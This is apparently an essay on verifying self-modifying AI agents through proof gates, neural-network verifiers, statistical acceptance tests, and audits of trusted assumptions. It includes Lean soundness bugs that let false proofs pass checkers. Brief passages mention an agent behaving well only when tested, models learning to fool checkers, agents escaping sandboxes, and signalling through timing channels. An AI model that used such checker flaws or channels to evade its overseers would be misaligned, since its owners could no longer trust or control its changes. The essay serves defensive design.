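Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed guaranteed bounds for a much larger network, with more than a billion weights. They used this network, which had only one hidden layer, to measure memory use. The calculation needed 26.8 gigabytes on one graphics processor, or 13.5 gigabytes on each of two. They also completed a full proof for one of the competition's image classifiers, a ResNet, with its weights divided between two processors.

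Language models are even harder to verify, both because of their size and because most questions about them concern every text that someone might type. Robustness has a more natural set of inputs to check, the images close to a given one. With 50,000 possible text tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. The paper proposes proving properties over sets of texts with a simple formal description, such as all strings that match a given pattern. Training a model so that its output can't change quickly with its input also makes some proofs possible, but according to the paper it reduces accuracy and gives weak guarantees.

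The competition's new format for stating properties, VNN-LIB 2.0, may be useful for self-modifying agents because one property can now refer to several networks. A gate could require a proof that the new network's output stays within 0.01 of the old one's for every input in some set. This is the nearest equivalent of conservative extension for weights. As with Amin's tower, the gate should compare each new network with the original version, so that small changes can't add up.

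### Rounding and missing certificates

Verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, whereas real networks round the result of every operation. Ladner and colleagues describe how this affected earlier competitions. The organisers used to accept a counterexample that met the conditions to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it with an input slightly outside the permitted set, and both could count as correct.

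In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the conditions exactly. If the network's output violated the property only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ was allowed, the tool still received its points, but its counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that borderline answers can still depend on how a particular computer runs the network. A gate should therefore require a margin larger than any rounding error, such as y > 0.01 instead of y > 0.

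The competition also cannot detect a false claim of proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. As with the solvers that check contracts, a gate should therefore require a certificate it can check, such as the list of strips.

### Proofs based on how a model works

Bounds on each neuron are computed without using knowledge of the algorithm the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of such algorithms, may allow shorter proofs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this on small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that return the largest of K numbers. The goal is to prove a lower bound on the share of inputs that the model gets right.

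Suppose K is 4 and there are 64 possible numbers. The most direct proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. Suppose also that a researcher thinks the model works by attending most to the largest number and copying it. In simplified form, a proof based on this explanation must show that the larger number in each of 2,016 pairs gets more attention, and that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. This takes far less computation, but the bound is usually looser, because the proof must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

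*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. More faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds and more efficient proofs. An explanation can therefore serve as an untrusted certificate. If an agent changes its weights and submits an outdated explanation, the program should return a bound that is weaker but still valid.

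The method has not gone far beyond toy models. The 2024 transformers had a single layer and lacked some standard components of language models. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern that an explanation could describe. Suppose that 100 parts of a model each contribute an error of plus or minus 0.1. If the signs are random, the total is typically around 1, but a proof has to allow for all the errors having the same sign, which gives 10. The paper suggests replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour, which might scale better but, unlike proofs, would not rule out any behaviour.

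A bound on accuracy is also a weak safety guarantee, because a proof that a model is right on at least 95% of inputs does not show what it does on the rest.

### Verifying the code that trains the model

A model's loss is a number that measures its mistakes. Training repeatedly calculates the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Suppose the model is p = wx and the loss is (p − t)², with input x = 2, weight w = 3 and target t = 5. Then p is 6 and the loss is 1. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating the gradient, works backwards from the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to p is 2(6 − 5) = 2, and the derivative of p with respect to w is x = 2, so the gradient is 2 × 2 = 4. An error in either derivative could make training adjust the weight in the wrong direction.

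In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) proved that backpropagation is correct for a large class of networks. Their library lets a programmer define, train and analyse networks inside Lean. It represents a network as a graph of basic operations, and the theorem states that backpropagation gives the correct derivative for the whole graph if the derivative rule for every operation is correct. Proofs about new networks can therefore reuse the rules for their parts. The library includes components of language models, image models and other modern systems, though its introductory example is a layer with two inputs and one output that trains on three data points for ten steps.

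TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, train it and prove bounds on its outputs. This matters because a network normally passes through several file formats on its way to a verifier, and each conversion can change its meaning. George and colleagues point out that a robustness certificate for a network with the wrong padding (the values added around the edge of an image) is still valid, but describes a different computation from the intended one. TorchLean also treats results from outside verifiers as certificates and checks them in Lean.

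George and colleagues also prove that FlashAttention, a faster way of computing a transformer's attention step, is equivalent to the usual definition. A self-modifying agent could use such a theorem to justify replacing a slow component with a fast one. However, the theorem covers only the mathematical specification, so an error in the code that runs on graphics processors could still change the result.

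Even perfect training code does not limit what a model learns. If the training data reward deception, a correct gradient will make the model better at deceiving.

### Accepting changes on statistical evidence

When nobody can prove that an update is good, an agent can test it and limit the chance of being fooled by luck. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test of whether the new version has a higher average score than the current one. Their guarantee requires that:

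- the scoring rule and the source of test cases stay the same;
- the agent fixes the new version before collecting the evidence, so that it can't pick whichever version happened to do well on those cases;
- each test has a maximum chance of error, set in advance, and failed attempts count against the total;
- the agent can't alter the scorer, the test data or the record of past attempts.

The limit on the total matters because errors accumulate. If an agent proposes 20 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Wu and colleagues instead divide a fixed total δ among the attempts. One option is to give attempt k the share δ/(k(k + 1)). Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the shares add up to δ even if the attempts never end. The chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at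 most the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most δ, even if the attempts aren't independent.

Later attempts need more evidence because their shares are smaller. The table uses δ = 5% and a formula from the paper for a number of test cases that is enough to give a real improvement a 90% chance of acceptance. Scores run from 0 to 1. (More efficient tests may need fewer cases.)

| Attempt | Permitted chance of error | Cases for a gain of 0.1 | Cases for a gain of 0.01 |
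|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2,400 | 236,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 3,700 | 368,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 5,000 | 503,000 |

The hundredth attempt needs only about twice as many cases as the first, so accumulated error is manageable. The size of the gain matters more, since a gain one tenth as large needs a hundred times as many cases.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which a system adjusted a numerical integration program over 40 rounds. When the system adopted every change that looked better on eight trial cases, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. In a much shorter test on a real image classifier, the system accepted one update and rejected the next. A result like this certifies one set of weights. Showing that a training procedure tends to produce good weights requires separate evidence.

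*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar statistics to an agent that rewrites its harness while its language model stays the same. It addresses the risk that a change may fix old failures but cause new ones. Suppose an agent always fails on 20% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, and the rule allows the average score on the successful tasks to change by up to 0.05. The worst possible loss is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the change must gain more than 0.04 overall, which means fixing more than a fifth of the failures. Measurement error raises the requirement further.

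This rule eventually blocks every change. With the same allowance of 0.05 and a total measurement error of 0.03, no change can pass once the agent succeeds on about 92% of tasks, because even fixing all the remaining failures wouldn't outweigh the possible loss. Cai and colleagues propose another rule that uses each candidate's measured losses instead of assuming the worst. They also show that the guaranteed gains add up over a series of changes if the total chance of error stays within a limit and the mix of tasks doesn't change.

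Statistical acceptance is much weaker than proof, even when all its assumptions hold, because it concerns averages and can miss a disaster on a rare task. If one task in 1,000 involves a company's backups and a new version always deletes them, the average score falls by at most 0.001, which a small improvement elsewhere would outweigh. Testing directly for violations helps, but even after 3,000 independent trials without one, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 1 in 1,000. An agent that takes a million actions could therefore still commit around 1,000 violations, whereas a proof could rule them all out.

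The assumptions behind statistical tests may also fail. An agent that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during tests, and then no number of test cases would reveal the problem. If an update changes which tasks people give the agent, the old test cases no longer represent its work. For self-modifying agents, statistical tests seem best suited to deciding which versions perform better, and proofs and permission limits to preventing actions that must never happen.

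### Why nobody can yet prove a model honest

A verifier needs a set of inputs and a formula to check against the network's outputs. There is no accepted formula for honesty. An honest speaker, roughly, asserts only what they believe, so the formula would have to identify a model's beliefs from its weights and internal activity, and researchers haven't agreed on how to define belief in those terms.

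The obvious substitutes are different properties. Requiring every answer to be true would fail an honest model that made a mistake and pass a dishonest one that happened to be right. It would also require a program that can decide what is true. Requiring consistent answers would pass a model that always tells the same lie. Another option is to train a second program to read the model's beliefs from its internal activity and compare them with its answers. A proof could then show that the two agree, but it wouldn't show that the program reads beliefs correctly, and retraining the model could make its readings wrong. (This is an extreme case of the wider problem of writing a specification that matches what people want.)

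Some narrow parts of honesty can be stated formally. Suppose a user asks an agent whether a file still exists. A guarded call can compare the model's yes or no with the disk and, if they disagree, use the result of the check. The agent will then report correctly whether the file exists, whatever its weights, as long as the check works. However, the contract does not prevent the agent from omitting that it replaced the file's contents an hour ago.

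## Finding the assumptions the proof rests on

A contract can make an agent report correctly whether a file exists, but only if the program that reads the disk works. Every guarantee has conditions like this, and most do not appear in the theorem. For example, the theorem `spend_ok` is about natural numbers, but the agent's owner cares about money in a bank account. An audit has to examine each of the several layers between the two.

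| Layer | What failure could look like for the spending agent | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The limit applies to each day, but the owner meant each month | Ask someone other than the author to put the theorem into words, and try cases it should forbid |
| Model of the environment | The bank charges twice for one request | Repeat, delay and drop messages on purpose, and compare the agent's records with the bank's |
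| Proof checker | It accepts a proof of False | Recheck every proof with independent checkers |
| Compiler or interpreter | The running code computes something different from the source | Run both versions on the same inputs, or verify the compiled code |
| Runtime | A fault in memory management overwrites the total b | Fuzz it, which means feeding it millions of random or malformed inputs |
| Operating system | Another program changes b | Use a verified system, and check how it is configured |
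| Hardware | A stray bit flip changes b | Use error-correcting memory, and stay within the rated operating conditions |

### What seL4 still assumes

seL4's developers have published an audit of this kind. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, which controls the computer's memory and keeps programs apart. It is not an interpreter kernel or a proof checker, but if an agent and its gate run on the same computer, the operating-system kernel stops the agent from overwriting the gate.

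Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C follow an abstract specification. According to seL4's list of known caveats, this specification ensures that no program reads or writes without authority and that properly configured components stay isolated from each other. According to System Knowledge's *seL4 verification*, the work was finished in 2009 and took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of C. That is about 435 lines of C per person-year, roughly a sixth of the median rate in Theorem Labs' survey.

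The proof still rests on a list of assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct. They mostly handle entry to the kernel and exit from it.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel and put it into the right starting state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and its caches and address tables do not affect the kernel's behaviour.
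- No device overwrites the kernel through direct memory access, by which hardware such as a network card can write to memory without going through the processor. Drivers for such devices need their own verification.
- For confidentiality, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel.

seL4's developers know that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. The theorem is still valid, but it shows only that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model. An agent could therefore signal through the timing of its messages on seL4 too.

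Memory protection involves a subtler risk. The proof assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and the developers justify this by proving certain conditions about the kernel. But they chose those conditions by hand, and the proof assistant cannot detect any they missed.

The list used to be longer. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler was correct, but on some processors an automatic tool now verifies the compiled code against the C source code. Listing assumptions also helps later researchers see what they could verify.

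Andronick points out in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that using seL4 does not by itself make a system safe. Someone who downloads it may run a configuration that the proofs do not cover. Even a verified configuration enforces only the permissions the system's designer sets. If the designer mistakenly gives the agent write access to the gate's memory, seL4 will correctly let the agent write there.

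The seL4 developers think an error in Isabelle, the proof assistant that checked most of the proof, is much less likely to cause trouble than the assumptions above. That is reasonable for seL4, whose developers wanted a correct proof, but less so for a gate, which receives proofs from a proposer that may be looking for faults in the checker.

### False proofs that passed Lean

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

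skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* excerpts the Lean developers' explanation, which involves two unrelated faults. In Lean, a programmer can define a type by listing the ways to build its values, and can nest the new type inside another, as when a tree contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles a nested definition by generating an auxiliary type and checking that. If the auxiliary type did not use some parameter, the parameter disappeared before the kernel had checked it, so an invalid term could hide there. Lean's front end would have caught the term, but a Lean program can send a definition directly to the kernel.

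Nanoda did examine the hidden term, but the older version had a fault in how it checked expressions that extract one field from a record, and the hidden term was such an expression. Someone had reported and fixed this fault a week before the report about Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

A second checker still helps, since this proof passed only because both had faults. But multiplying their error rates would be a mistake. If each checker accepted one false proof in 1,000, both would accept one in a million only if their errors were independent. A proposer can search for a false proof that exploits faults in both at once.

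Checkers can also share faults. *Lean4lean*, a checker for Lean written in Lean, had the Collatz fault too, because its code for nested definitions was ported from the official kernel. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, these definitions are among the last parts its correctness proof has yet to cover. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that work on this proof had already exposed one soundness bug.

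For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers recommend the tool comparator. It runs the submitted code in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as inert data and compares that data with a trusted statement. Lean notes that the fault Hulin found in July did not affect comparator, because it needed a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. The Collatz fault, however, survives the export. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list fixes for five soundness faults, including these two. According to Lean (2026), two of the five affect users of comparator.

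Even that version accepted another proof of False, which Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes. To save time, the kernel stored which terms it had found equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it could conclude that A equals C even when a direct comparison would have failed. It did this only when A and C had the same hash, a short number computed from each term. The false proof uses terms whose hashes match at one stage but not at a later one. The kernel therefore treated the terms as equal at the first stage but not at the later one, and built an induction rule that contradicted its own computation. In Lean's test results, 12 current checkers reject the proof, but rpylean and nyaya accept it.

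Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* says that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, so Lean is not unusual in having them.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a $256 bet on how long a false proof could go unnoticed. Max, who has used formal methods for about eight years, bets that within a year a false AI-written proof will pass comparator and fool experienced Lean programmers for at least 48 hours. Thomas, who reviews Lean programs for a living, bets against it. He expects more faults but thinks exploits are brittle. For example, Lean gives an error if someone writes out the bad Collatz definition as ordinary source code and feeds it back in.

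An automatic gate has no expert reviewers, and it may install a change seconds after the checker accepts it. Thomas's round trip through source code would add another check for little extra work. The gate should also require several current checkers to agree, keep every exported proof, and recheck them all whenever someone fixes a checker. If an old proof then fails, the owner has to restore the version from before the change that proof supported, because everything the agent did afterwards may depend on that change.

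### Candle, a checker with its own proof

Verifying the checker removes more of the risk. a16z crypto's *Reading a machine theorem* acknowledges that a user of HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, trusts its small kernel, the OCaml runtime that executes it, the operating system and the hardware. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* presents Candle, a clone of HOL Light that has been proved sound. The soundness theorem states that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic, and it covers the machine code that runs, including the compiler Candle uses at runtime.

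The theorem covers only what Candle "exports", meaning what it sends through a special output channel that its kernel controls. By default, this channel prints to the same place as ordinary text, so a gate that reads Candle's printed output could accept text from a malicious proof script as a theorem. To prevent this, the gate's builder needs to give the channel its own destination by editing a C function and rebuilding the system.

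Candle's soundness proof was checked in HOL4, so a fault in HOL4 could in principle undermine it. But HOL4 only had to check that one proof, written by people who wanted it to be right, and a proposer that submits proofs to Candle has no opportunity to attack HOL4. This is an advantage over an unverified checker. One drawback is that Candle checks proofs in higher-order logic, so a designer using it cannot simply reuse theorems from Lean.

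### Compilers and runtimes

A proof about a program's source code can be correct even though the compiled program behaves differently. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) found such a mismatch in the Lean function that extracts part of a string. When asked for one byte at an enormous position past the end of the string, the function's logical definition returned the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

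Trail of Bits turned this into a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Ordinary evaluation proved that the extract was empty, while `native_decide`, using the compiled version, proved that it was not. Anything can be proved from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and `native_decide` had added an axiom to the theorem's list of axioms, so a gate that checks the list would have rejected the proof.

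Refusing that axiom protects the checker but not the running agent. Suppose an agent's tool emails an extract from a private file, and a correct proof using only permitted axioms shows that it sends nothing for positions beyond the end of the file. With this fault, the compiled tool could still send the whole file. Running the logical and compiled versions on the same extreme inputs might reveal the difference, so compilers and runtimes need testing even when the programs have proofs.

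A test of lean-zip, a file-compression library, suggests that such testing is most useful on code the proofs don't cover. Ten AI agents had written the library in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for files smaller than a gigabyte. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the tester removed the theorems and documentation and had another AI agent attack the code. Over 105 million runs found no memory faults in the library's own code, but they did find the overflow in Lean's runtime mentioned earlier and a fault in lean-zip's unverified code for reading archive headers.

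Both faults involved the size of a file. The archive reader accepted the size in the header without checking it and crashed when it tried to reserve several exabytes. The runtime added 24 bytes to each requested size, and for sizes close to 2⁶⁴ the sum wrapped around to a small number, as in the faulty spending test. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and copied far more data into that space.

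### Where three verified systems failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern more systematically in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They read and tested the code of three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers, and found 16 bugs.

| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
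| The verified protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The shim layer, which connects verified code to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The zeros in the first row are impressive because Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs for more than eight months, and mature systems without proofs have many of them. Verification worked where people applied it. The failures were concentrated at the boundary of the verified code, in interface code that was typically only a few hundred lines long.

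One bug in Verdi let a client include a second command inside a request. The client asked for the value of a key whose name contained a line break followed by the text of another request. The server treated this as two requests and sent two answers. From then on, each client request received the answer to an earlier one, so a request for key1 returned the value of key2. The proof about the protocol was still correct, but the protocol had received requests that no client meant to send.

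The fault in Chapar was that its algorithm assumed reliable message delivery, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or repeat messages. For example, a client might store "NA" under a key and then replace it with "Request". If the network then delivered the first message again, the server would restore "NA".

The faults in the tools are the most worrying for a gate. Two of the three could make IronFleet's framework report an incorrect program as verified, one when the operating system delivered a signal and the other when libraries were incompatible. A gate's own scripts could fail in the same way if they treat a checker crash as a pass. The gate should admit a change only when the checker explicitly accepts it.

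Fonseca and colleagues used these bugs to build a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16. It tests only the unverified parts and concentrates on their boundary with the verified code. The study covers only three prototypes, and because it focused on their source code and specifications, it may undercount faults in other trusted parts. For an agent, the results still suggest first testing the code that carries out requests, since that code connects the programs covered by the proof to the outside world.

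### A modelled effect and a real one

A proof about an action applies only to the symbol that represents it. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Erik Meijer, illustrates this with a small language for file operations. An agent writes its plan as data, using operations to read a file, remove a file or finish with an answer. A property called `NoDeletion` has rules for reading and finishing but none for removing, so no plan that removes a file can satisfy it. A plan that reads a file and reports its length satisfies it, whatever the file contains.

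A separate interpreter then carries out the plan. Every theorem about `NoDeletion` remains true even if that interpreter deletes files whenever it handles a read. Even an interpreter that isn't malicious can remove data this way. On Unix systems, some things that look like files are pipes between programs, and reading from a pipe removes the data. The proof's symbol for reading doesn't include this effect.

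The spending agent has the same problem with its bank. Suppose the agent requests a payment of 3, but the connection fails before the bank's reply arrives. The harness sends the request again, and the bank carries out both. The agent's record b has gone up by 3, but the owner has paid 6. The invariant b ≤ L still holds because it limits only b. To link b to the amount the owner pays, the designer needs a further assumption, such as that the bank ignores a repeated request with the same identification number. Someone can test that assumption by sending the same request twice.

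A proof that an agent cannot reach the network usually also models the sandbox around it as having no way out. This assumption can be false. In 2026, some laboratory agents left their intended test environments, including in the Hugging Face incident that *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* mentions.

### Why true theorems may not add up

Even if every layer works, theorems about separate checks can all be true while the agent as a whole does something forbidden. Suppose the limit is 10, the agent has spent 6, and two of its tools each try to buy something for 3 at the same moment:

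1. Both tools read b = 6.
2. Both test whether 3 ≤ 10 − 6, and both tests succeed.
3. Both tools pay, and each records a new total of 9.

The theorem `spend_ok` applies to each purchase, since 6 + 3 ≤ 10. The recorded total is also within the limit, but the agent has spent 12. Enforcing the limit also requires that nothing else can change the total between reading `b` and recording the new value. That is a property of the harness, so no theorem about `spend` alone could establish it.

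More generally, let each check i come with a theorem Aᵢ → Gᵢ, which means that the check guarantees Gᵢ if the assumption Aᵢ holds when it starts. To combine a series of checks, the designer also has to prove that

- the starting state satisfies A₁;
- each guarantee Gᵢ implies the next assumption Aᵢ₊₁;
- nothing that happens between two checks makes Gᵢ false.

In the example, the last condition fails because each tool's payment makes the other's reading of b out of date. File access can fail in the same way. A harness may confirm that a path lies inside the agent's folder, but another process may then replace part of the path with a link before the file is written. Because of these gaps, Eisenach and colleagues claim no safety theorem for a whole L3M session. An auditor can write down the assumption behind each check and look for the theorem, test or person responsible for making it true.

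### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes making the most important of these assumptions part of the design. In its approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can inspect, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the spending agent, the world model would include the bank, and the specification would refer to the money that leaves the account rather than to the variable b.

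The main dispute is about the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs establish facts about symbols, and that many of the threats people worry about most involve systems too complex to model well enough. For example, proving that a machine for making DNA can never produce a harmful virus would require predicting what any sequence of DNA does inside a human body. The seL4 developers accept a version of this point, saying that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and need other kinds of evidence.

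One reply is that a world model can be useful without being exact. It only has to allow everything that can really happen. If every real course of events is among those in the model, and none of those in the model is forbidden, then nothing forbidden happens. Suppose the designer isn't sure how the bank treats repeated requests but is confident that it never charges more than twice. The agent could then pay only if

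2c ≤ L − b,

and add 2c to b until a bank statement shows the true charge. The limit now holds whether the bank charges once, twice or not at all. The cost is that with L = 10 and nothing spent, the agent can't make a purchase of 6, although it would usually have been safe.

This reply works well for a bank, whose possible responses are few and easy to check against its records, but badly for biology. A model that allowed every effect a DNA sequence might conceivably have would lead the verifier to refuse almost everything. In either case, nobody can prove that the model leaves nothing out, however many observations they make, though a single observation can show that it is wrong, for instance if the bank charges three times. The agent can at least compare what happens with what the model allows and stop at the first difference, but that may be too late if the harm can't be undone.

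Meijer raises a separate objection about the specification, which is that a proof system cannot supply the meaning of an undefined safety policy. "The answer is safe" can be written as `IsSafe answer`, but nobody can prove it without defining `IsSafe`, and everyday judgments about harmful text do not provide a definition. Defenders can reply that narrow specifications, such as "no file is deleted" and "no more than L leaves the account", are worth proving even if nobody can define safety in general. I think this is right, but it gives up much of what the phrase "guaranteed safe AI" seems to imply.

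The verifier is the component that already exists, but the faults in Lean show that it also needs care. If developers train a model by rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepts, a proof that exploits a fault in the checker earns the same reward as a valid one. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* warns that such training could teach models to deceive the checker and the people who review its results. It proposes more varied checkers, a verified kernel for Lean and verified sandboxes, and people are working on all three.

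LLMbda has all three components on a small scale: the calculus is the world model, noninterference is the specification, and Lean is the verifier. The model is almost certainly accurate for a simulated bank, but it falls far short of describing the wider world in which an agent's actions have consequences.

### Properties of a machine and effects on people

The hardest specifications to write are about people. The rule "the agent sends each customer at most one email a day" concerns only the machine's behavior, so a designer can define it with a counter and a clock, and a gate can reject any change that lacks a proof of preserving it. "The agent never pressures a customer into buying" is harder to define because it depends on how the emails affect their readers. The same sentence may reassure one customer and frighten another, and neither reaction appears in the agent's code.

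A designer could add customers to the world model, with rules for how they respond to different messages. The proof would then hold for the modelled customers, but whether it held for real ones would depend on a psychological theory far less reliable than the rest of the trusted base. An agent that rewrites its own messages could also easily move outside the range of cases the theory was based on.

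Proving a machine property that limits the harm is usually better. For example, the agent could have to wait a day before completing a large sale and accept every cancellation made within a month. Both rules are easy to state formally, and they protect customers even if no one can define pressure. The owner has to ask customers to find out whether they still feel pressured.
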